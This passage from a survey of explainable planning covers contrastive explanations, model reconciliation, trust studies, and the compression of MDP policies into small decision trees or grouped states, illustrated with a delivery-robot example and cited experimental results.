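Their method is for plans in which every action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, the program must also distinguish between the questions "why not this time?" and "why not every time?". Suppose a collision counts as 25 minutes and the robot takes the detour, for a total of 9.25. For the first question, the alternative is to try the direct route once and take the detour if that fails, which would total 9.75. For the second, it is to try the direct route until it works, which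 would total 9.875. Both are worse than the present plan.

Adding a constraint usually increased planning time only slightly. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about twelve planning problems, and in each problem the median increase was less than four seconds. For 86 of the questions, the planner failed to find any plan in time. For some of the harder problems, adding a constraint led to a better plan than the original. In one case, the plan went from 256 units of time to about 171. Adding a constraint can't improve an optimal plan, so a "why not" question can also reveal that the planner stopped too early.

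*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change. Users can ask why an action does not happen earlier or later, or why the plan does not use it less often. The program keeps answering with alternative plans and their costs until the user trusts the plan. This stopping point is questionable because a user can come to trust a bad plan.

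Planners based on Monte Carlo tree search have to answer differently, because they may have barely explored the user's suggestion. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) deals with a planner that assigns passengers to vehicles. A user can ask why a passenger did not get another vehicle. The reason may be that this would break a rule, or that the search did not look far enough ahead. In the second case, the program has to search further before it can answer fully.

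### Which wishes exclude each other

Users may keep asking for plans that are impossible. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) therefore explains the whole range of possible policies instead of one choice. The user lists desired properties, each with a threshold, such as "at most 6 minutes on average" or "at least a 90 percent chance of success". The program finds the smallest sets of properties, with the loosest thresholds, that no policy can satisfy together.

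Suppose the delivery robot's owner lists four wishes: at most 4 minutes, at most 6 minutes, at most 0.1 collisions and at most 0.2 collisions. Among the four fixed policies, the program would report two conflicts:

- At most 6 minutes excludes at most 0.1 collisions.
- At most 4 minutes excludes at most 0.2 collisions.

It would not list the conflict between 4 minutes and 0.1 collisions, since either of the other conflicts implies it. The owner can see that 6 minutes and 0.2 collisions are compatible, and that a limit of 0.1 collisions requires more than 6 minutes.

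In an example from the article, an aircraft has to reach an airport while the wind sometimes pushes it sideways. The best policy for avoiding a thunderstorm succeeds with probability 0.78, but it avoids heavy traffic with probability only 0.17. Another policy avoids the storm with probability 0.75 and the traffic with probability 0.36. Any policy with a better chance of avoiding traffic would have no chance of avoiding the storm. A pilot who saw only the first policy could easily miss that accepting a slightly higher risk from the storm would more than double the chance of avoiding traffic.

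Finding these conflicts can be much harder than finding one good policy, especially when policies can't choose actions at random. The most successful method finished 497 of 1,047 test problems within 30 minutes each, including 50 of 90 problems based on a company's storage of incoming parts. Another version computes all undominated policies first. This often takes longer, but answering each question afterwards takes a fraction of a second, which would suit an owner who wants to try many combinations.

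Steinmetz and colleagues tested computing time but did not test their explanations with people. They cite a 2022 study by Eifler and others, in which explanations of this kind improved people's understanding of plans with no random outcomes.

### Correcting the user's picture of the model

The owner may also disagree with the plan because of a false belief about the building. Suppose the owner thinks the direct route works 60 percent of the time. If that were true, the detour would be better, so the robot's choice looks like a mistake to the owner. More detail about the rejected plans won't help much if the owner doesn't believe the planner's numbers.

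*Model reconciliation* compares the user's model with the planner's and looks for the fewest corrections to the user's model that would make the plan optimal there too. Krarup and colleagues credit the approach to 2017 work by Chakraborti and others. Here, the explanation would be that the direct route works 80 percent of the time. If the owner also believes that going fast causes 0.3 collisions instead of 0.2, the program doesn't correct this error, because slow is the better choice at the Junction under either number.

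Finding the shortest list of corrections may require the program to plan again for many combinations of them. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 combinations. The program also needs a model of what the user believes, which is usually a guess. Saulières describes versions of the method for a user whose beliefs are uncertain and for several users with different beliefs.

In this form, only the owner's beliefs change, even though the name suggests a compromise. If the direct route really works 60 percent of the time, as the owner believes, the program replaces a true belief with a false one. Krarup and colleagues note that in general either the owner's model or the program's may have to change. The explanation at least shows the owner which number is in dispute, and the owner can check it by counting how often the robot gets through.

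### Free text and learned behaviour

A language model can replace fixed sentence patterns with ordinary prose and answer questions that no pattern covers. But it can also write a convincing reason that is unrelated to the planner's calculation. An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the choice.

A program can test an explanation of an MDP planner's choice by changing the stated reason and planning again. If the explanation is that the robot goes direct because the route works 80 percent of the time, the program can lower that number. Below 70 percent the robot takes the detour, so the explanation passes. Suppose instead the explanation is that the robot goes direct because it can make up for the risk by going slow at the Junction. Every fact in this explanation is correct, but it fails because both routes lead to the same Junction, and the robot would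 go direct even if it had to go fast afterwards. A sentence template that the planner fills in can't invent a reason like this, but it can still leave out the reason that decided the choice.

A learned policy often has no such number to change, so *TREX* changes the policy's behaviour instead. It records runs of a trained policy, cuts them into short pieces and groups the pieces by similar movement. It then trains one copy of the policy on all the recordings and further copies on recordings with one group left out, a different group for each copy. The differences between the copies show how each kind of movement affects the objectives.

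One test used a simulated two-legged robot that had to run fast and save energy. When the two goals had equal weight, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the score for speed by 34 percent and lowered the score for saving energy by 15 percent. Leaving out the longest strides had the opposite effect. When speed had a weight of 75 percent, leaving out any one group made little difference.

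These results describe the copies, which do not always behave like the original. With equal weights, the copy's speed score was 10 percent below the original's for the running robot and 23 percent below for a swimming robot. The method also requires training another copy for every group of movements. *TREX* supports its interpretations with pictures of the movements but does not test whether they help a user choose a policy.

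### Can an explanation make people trust a wrong model?

In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, explanations cut the approval of wrong plans from about 56 to 25 percent when the planner had the wrong weights. This is evidence against the worry that a good explanation will persuade people to accept a bad plan in such cases. But the times and collision figures in that study were correct. If the planner's model is wrong, the numbers in the explanation will be wrong too, and the explanation might still persuade people to accept a bad plan.

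Suppose the direct route works 60 percent of the time, but the model assumes 80 percent. The explanation would still show the detour adding 20 minutes per collision avoided, so an owner who considers a collision as bad as a 15-minute delay would approve the direct route. The detour would actually avoid 0.167 collisions on average and take 1.67 minutes longer, or 10 minutes per collision avoided, so the owner should prefer it. The explanation has made the owner more confident in the wrong plan, even though the owner read it correctly and applied the right priorities.

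*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) found that giving reasons raises trust. In an online study, 100 people saw three routes on a grid, with different explanations. They trusted "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" more than the same sentence without the reason. They also trusted a list of every step more than a list of only the steps where the choice mattered, although the shorter list took less time to read. Every route in the study was optimal, so trusting it was always correct, and giving a reason might have raised trust just as much for a bad route.

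More explanation isn't always better, even for persuading people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences instead of an MDP. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague is not in her office. If the user asks why the program did not fetch a colleague's card, two factors are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

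Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers, and that these led to more trust and confidence that the system was correct. But overall, explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Trust and confidence are also poor measures of success here, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong plan would raise both.

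A stricter test would be to give people plans from correct and incorrect models and count how often they approve each. Anderson and colleagues accidentally ran something close to this test, because their program's estimates were faulty. The bars helped eight people find the fault by showing an expected penalty that made no sense in the game. An explanation can expose a wrong model only if it shows something people can compare with what they know. The average times and collisions of whole plans rarely allow this comparison, because few owners have measured them.

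Users may also want to check the model before they ask about particular actions. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mostly about the model, and asked about actions only once they trusted it. The delivery robot's owner has probably never seen the model, but the planner could add one sentence to its explanation: "This plan assumes that the direct route works 80 percent of the time, and below 70 percent the detour would be better." A caretaker whose records show 60 percent would then know that the plan is wrong and which number to correct.

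## Can the plan be made short enough to read?

Explaining one choice doesn't shorten the plan, and someone who has to follow or approve the plan may want to read all of it.

### From a table to a tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Suppose the delivery robot's owner sets a deadline of 6 minutes, counts a collision as 15 minutes and counts a late delivery as 10. The best action at the Junction then depends on the clock. If the model follows the clock for an hour, the table has 122 rows, one for each minute from 0 to 60 at each of the two places. The same plan fits into a small tree:

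```
At Start?
  yes: go direct
  no:  later than minute 3?
         no:  go slow
         yes: later than minute 5?
                no:  go fast
                yes: go slow
```

This tree has seven *nodes*: three questions and four actions.

To build a tree, a program checks whether all rows of the table have the same action. If they do, it records that action and stops. Otherwise it tries every available question, picks the one that splits the rows into the two least mixed groups, and repeats the procedure on each group. The usual measure of mixing is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of rows with a given action. Entropy is 0 when all rows have the same action and 1 when two actions have half the rows each.

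This method is fast, but it doesn't always find the smallest tree. Suppose two switches, one at each end of a corridor, control the same lamp, and the robot should go fast only when the lamp is on. The state records the two switches but not the lamp. A question about either switch alone looks useless, because it splits the states into two groups that are each still half "fast" and half "slow". A program that looks only one question ahead may therefore begin with something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, even though the two switches together determine the right speed.

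A program may have to consider a huge number of combinations of questions to be certain it has found the smallest tree. Kinská and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Some plans may not have a short form. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that an optimal policy may need exponentially more space than the model, even when written as a logical circuit, which can be much more compact than a tree.

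Another approach is to limit the size of the tree and look for the best plan that fits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this for trees with at most three questions in a row. These trees came close to the best possible performance in 8 of 13 test problems. In a navigation problem, a tree with 7 questions did as well as the 68-question tree that the program dtControl built by copying the optimal policy exactly.

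*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for the shallowest decision tree that is optimal or nearly so. The method can also shrink trees built by other programs. For a model with 1.5 million states, it shrank one such tree by 90 percent with a 1 percent loss in performance.

### Leaving out what hardly matters

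The program dtControl 2+ε, which Kinská and colleagues presented in July 2026, makes trees shorter by leaving out decisions that have little effect. The user sets a number ε, and the program guarantees that the plan's value is within ε of the best possible.

The program first uses the model checker Storm to solve the MDP. In its most flexible setting, the program then records several optimal actions for a state instead of one. If left and right are equally good in one room and only right is good in the next, the single action "right" works for both rooms.

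The program can't allow every optimal action, though. For example, a robot might start in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and only have to get out eventually. Going through the connecting door is optimal in both rooms, because the robot can still leave from the other one. But if it always does this, it never gets out. The program therefore allows only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the robot closer to its goal. Where all actions are equally good, the program can also let the robot choose at random, since it will then get out sooner or later.

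The program then drops states that the tree doesn't need to cover:

- states that the robot never reaches from the start,
- states in which every action is allowed,
- states in which every choice leads to the same later state with the same reward on the way,
- states from which even the worst behaviour would lower the result by no more than ε.

Kinská and colleagues prove that these omissions together lose at most ε. In their tests, less than 1 percent of the states remained on average.

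The program then builds the tree, and can take the tree's questions from the conditions in the PRISM model, which often reflect what matters in the problem. It may also stop splitting a group of states that nearly agree and give them all the action with the most support, with important states counting more. This shortcut can lose more than ε, so Storm checks the result, and the program builds a more careful tree if the loss exceeds ε.

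The last step is pruning. One at a time, the program tries replacing each question whose two answers both lead directly to an action with a single action, and uses Storm to compute the value of the resulting plan. It keeps the replacement that loses the least value, and repeats this until any further replacement would make the loss exceed ε.

In the delivery robot's tree, pruning first removes the question about minute 5. The robot reaches the Junction after minute 5 in only 4 percent of deliveries, and going fast is then 0.25 minutes worse than going slow. Always going fast after minute 3 therefore loses 0.01 minutes on average and leaves five nodes. Also removing the question about minute 3 raises the total average loss to 0.21 minutes and leaves three nodes, with the robot going direct at Start and fast at the Junction.

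Kinská and colleagues describe a robot on a hillside that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10 percent chance of sending it south instead. The optimal policy has dozens of rows, and the older dtControl 2 turns it into a tree with 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces this to 21 without any loss. If the chance of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the side, and down. This plan is slightly worse than the optimal policy because the robot sometimes moves up where it should move right, and may then slide down repeatedly and hit an obstacle.

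### How much shorter the trees get

Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 models, most of them with 40,000 to 500,000 states. Its trees were always smaller than those of dtControl 2, and more than 100 times smaller for 12 models. dtPaynt, the program by Andriushchenko and colleagues, solved only 15 of the models, and 9 of its trees were larger than the new program's. The strongest alternative was dtNESt, which combines dtControl 2 with dtPaynt. The new program's trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's for 23 models and less than a tenth the size for 10. These comparisons use the new program's smallest tree from 12 settings, which favors it somewhat.

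With no loss, 15 models had trees of at most 15 nodes. The number of such models rose to 28 with ε at one in a million and to 30 with ε at 0.01. At 0.01, 18 models needed only a single node. A single-node tree contains one action. The system takes that action whenever it is available and otherwise chooses at random.

Some of the largest reductions come from models in which there was little to decide. In one, five processes compete for a shared resource, and the aim is for the first process to reach a certain stage. Once that process takes one particular step, it will reach that stage whatever happens next. dtControl 2 still recorded a decision for every state and needed 171,373 nodes, while the new program needed one. In another model, a network of ten processes recovers from a faulty start with probability 1 whichever actions are chosen, so the program had no decisions to record in a tree.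 Learning this about a model is useful, but a delivery plan with real trade-offs is unlikely to shrink as much.

A tree's node count does not show whether readers can understand it. Kinská and colleagues call trees with up to 15 nodes "explainable", but they measured only size and running time. They acknowledge that the difficulty of the conditions at the nodes matters too. When a plan needs memory, for example, a condition may be whether "automaton state" is at most 2. Storm assigns these state numbers arbitrarily, and they can change from one run to the next.

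### Planning with a cap on the number of states

In nature conservation, people carry out the plan themselves. In *Solving c-K-MDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres and Chades (2021) name the complexity of MDP models and their solutions as one barrier to using AI in this field. In *Solving K-MDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020) found that MDP policies puzzled experts. Describing the state with separate variables helped only when there were about ten or fewer.

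Their solution is to limit the number of states. A *K-MDP* merges the states of the original model into at most K groups and has one action per group. The aim is to find the grouping with the smallest loss in the worst state:

loss = max over s of [ V*(s) − V_K(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the best achievable value from state s in the original model, and V_K(s) is the value of following the simplified plan from there.

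The method that worked best puts two states in the same group if they have the same best action and their values fall into the same band. If the bands have width d, the band of state s is V*(s)/d, rounded up. The program searches for the narrowest bands that give no more than K groups. It then builds a small MDP by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities within each group, and solves it.

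The averaging causes the loss. All states in a group share a best action, so a manager who kept that action for each group would lose nothing. But the planner solves the small model afresh, and the averages can make another action look better. In return, managers get a small model they can draw as a diagram, with the groups as circles and the likely transitions as arrows.

One test problem concerns sea otters and northern abalone in British Columbia. Both are endangered, and the otters eat the abalone. Managers can introduce otters, remove some of them, act against abalone poachers, or divide their effort between removal and poaching. Another problem is how to delay the spread of an invasive mosquito from islands in the Torres Strait to mainland Australia:

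| Problem | Original states | States kept | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otters and abalone | 819 | 10 | less than 2.8% |
| Mosquitoes on three islands | 6,097 | 102 | 0.7% |
| Mosquitoes on three islands | 6,097 | 10 | no grouping found |

The method needs at least one group for every action in the optimal policy, so the cap on groups can't be very low when a plan uses many actions. Other methods did return ten groups for the mosquito problem, but they lost about 98 percent or more of the value. A plan can therefore be simplified to a certain size with almost no loss of value, but simplifying it further can remove nearly all its value.

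A later article by the same group, *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, reduced the otter problem to five states with a loss of 1 percent. The method also shrank a seven-dimensional problem about choosing nature reserves, but the solutions were still hard to interpret. For problems where the state is partly hidden, *K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues, 2021) reduced plans to diagrams with four to six nodes.

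Yang, Cho and Chades found in *Windowed A-K-MDP* (2026) that the 2020 search can miss better groupings because it wrongly assumes that wider bands never produce more groups. Suppose two states have the same best action and values of 2 and 3. Bands of width 1.5 put both states in the second band, bands of width 2 separate them, and bands of width 3 put them together again. Their method instead finds every width in a certain range at which the grouping can change, and usually tests all the resulting groupings. It found a better grouping in 25 of 33 cases and matched the old result in the other eight. For a model of the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird, it reduced 162 states to 13 with no loss, while the old search had lost 14.4 units of reward in the worst state.

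So some of the loss in earlier simplified plans came from the search, not from simplicity. Yang and colleagues add that a small number of states or a small loss doesn't show that people can interpret a plan.

### Summarising many plans

An owner who hasn't settled on weights needs an overview of many plans. For the delivery robot's original problem, a table listing three plans and the range of weights that suits each is enough.

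Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, look for summaries like this in larger problems. They run PRISM with weights spread evenly over their range and record each plan's weights, totals and actions in a table. The analysis then has several steps:

1. *Principal component analysis* finds the combinations of numbers along which the plans differ most. A related method, multiple correspondence analysis, does the same for actions, which are categories and not numbers.
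2. A clustering program sorts the plans into groups with similar features.
3. A learning program builds a decision tree that predicts the action at an important point from the weights.

One of the two systems studied is a robot that crosses a building with 69 locations and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion on people's privacy. The 215 plans fell into four groups, which the researchers labelled collision-avoidant, intrusiveness-avoidant, fast and balanced. One location, L11, was important for telling the groups apart. From there, plans that avoid intrusion typically go to a public area, and plans that avoid collisions go to a private one. Fast and balanced plans often don't visit L11 at all. A reader who wants to see how the weights change the plans can start with L11.

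The other system is a simulated fleet of drones that has to find targets without being shot down. Its 200 plans fell into three groups, which differed in what the drones do when they are in the second of five stretches, flying in tight formation at the third of four altitudes with their electronic defences on. If the weight on survival is below 0.82, the fleet descends two levels to an altitude where it can find more targets. Between 0.82 and 0.91 it stays level, and above 0.91 it climbs.

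The size of a group can be misleading. The group of riskiest plans contains 81.5 percent of the drone plans, mainly because the planner tried evenly spaced weights and the same behaviour is best for about four-fifths of their range. The share would be different if the planner had tried only the weights that commanders consider.

The summaries also leave out a good deal. With actions included, two dimensions captured 78 percent of the variation among the robot's plans and 56 percent among the drones' plans. The number of variables fell from 35 to 25 for the robot and from 80 to 35 for the drones, which is still a lot to read. Variation does not measure importance, since an action that is the same in almost every plan contributes little to the variation, even if somebody's safety depends on it.

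An expert has to choose the variables, name the groups and interpret the plots, and Wohlrab and colleagues expect untrained users to find the plots difficult. They intend the method for training people before they set weights, not for use while a robot is working. *Focusing on What Matters* (Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues, 2024) reports using the same kind of analysis in software design and manufacturing too.

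### What a short plan hides

Suppose a glass door at the Junction is shut in one delivery out of 2,000, and a robot going fast would break both the door and the parcel. If the planner maximises the chance of an intact delivery and ε is 0.001, the program may delete the instruction to slow down for the door, because deleting it lowers that chance by only 0.0005. Someone reading the shorter tree couldn't tell that the case exists. The table of collision advice for pilots consists largely of rare, dangerous cases like this one, so even a tiny ε could remove the advice that matters most.

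Giving a rare case a high enough cost can keep its instruction in the tree. If the planner minimises average cost and counts a broken door as 10,000 minutes, ignoring the door adds 5 minutes to the average cost per delivery, so the instruction stays for any reasonable ε. But this works only if the modeller thought of the door and gave it an appropriate cost.

K-MDPs measure the loss in the worst state, which gives more protection than an average. Yang and colleagues keep this measure because an average could hide a large loss in a rare but critical state. But a state that almost never occurs can then force the plan to have an extra group.

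Something similar happened with a model of two stations that share a network cable and have to deliver their messages as quickly as possible. With ε at one in a million, Kinská and colleagues got a five-node tree that included an instruction for messages that collide. With ε at 0.01, the tree had three nodes and no such instruction, so a reader would not learn from it that collisions happen. The system still acts when messages collide, because it picks an available action at random if the tree's action is unavailable.

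A small loss in the total score can also hide a large change in one objective. When pruning cuts the delivery robot's tree from seven nodes to three, the total rises by only 0.21 minutes, or about 2.5 percent. But expected collisions per delivery rise by more than 60 percent, from 0.199 to 0.325. Shorter trips offset most of that increase in the score. An owner who is unsure about weighting a collision at 15 minutes should see the short plan's totals for both time and collisions.

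There is little evidence that people understand short plans better. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues considered their ten-state otter plan clearly more interpretable than the original, but left tests with experts to future work. Wohlrab and colleagues did not evaluate usability. Nilsson (2023) did run a user study in *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, a master's thesis that Wohlrab supervised. Nilsson built a tool that shows on a map how a robot's best path changes with the weights and adds a short text about the alternatives. Participants thought aloud while using it and then rated how much each feature helped. They felt that it made the problem less complex, but such ratings can't show whether they would notice a bad plan.

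Sukkerd and colleagues' study of rejected alternatives had a stricter design, because each plan was either the best one for the given prices or not. Researchers could test short plans in the same way by giving some people the 33-node tree for the hillside robot and others the 5-node tree, then asking both groups what the robot will do when it is beside an obstacle. People might well answer faster with the shorter tree, but it omits some of the cases in which the robot gets into trouble.
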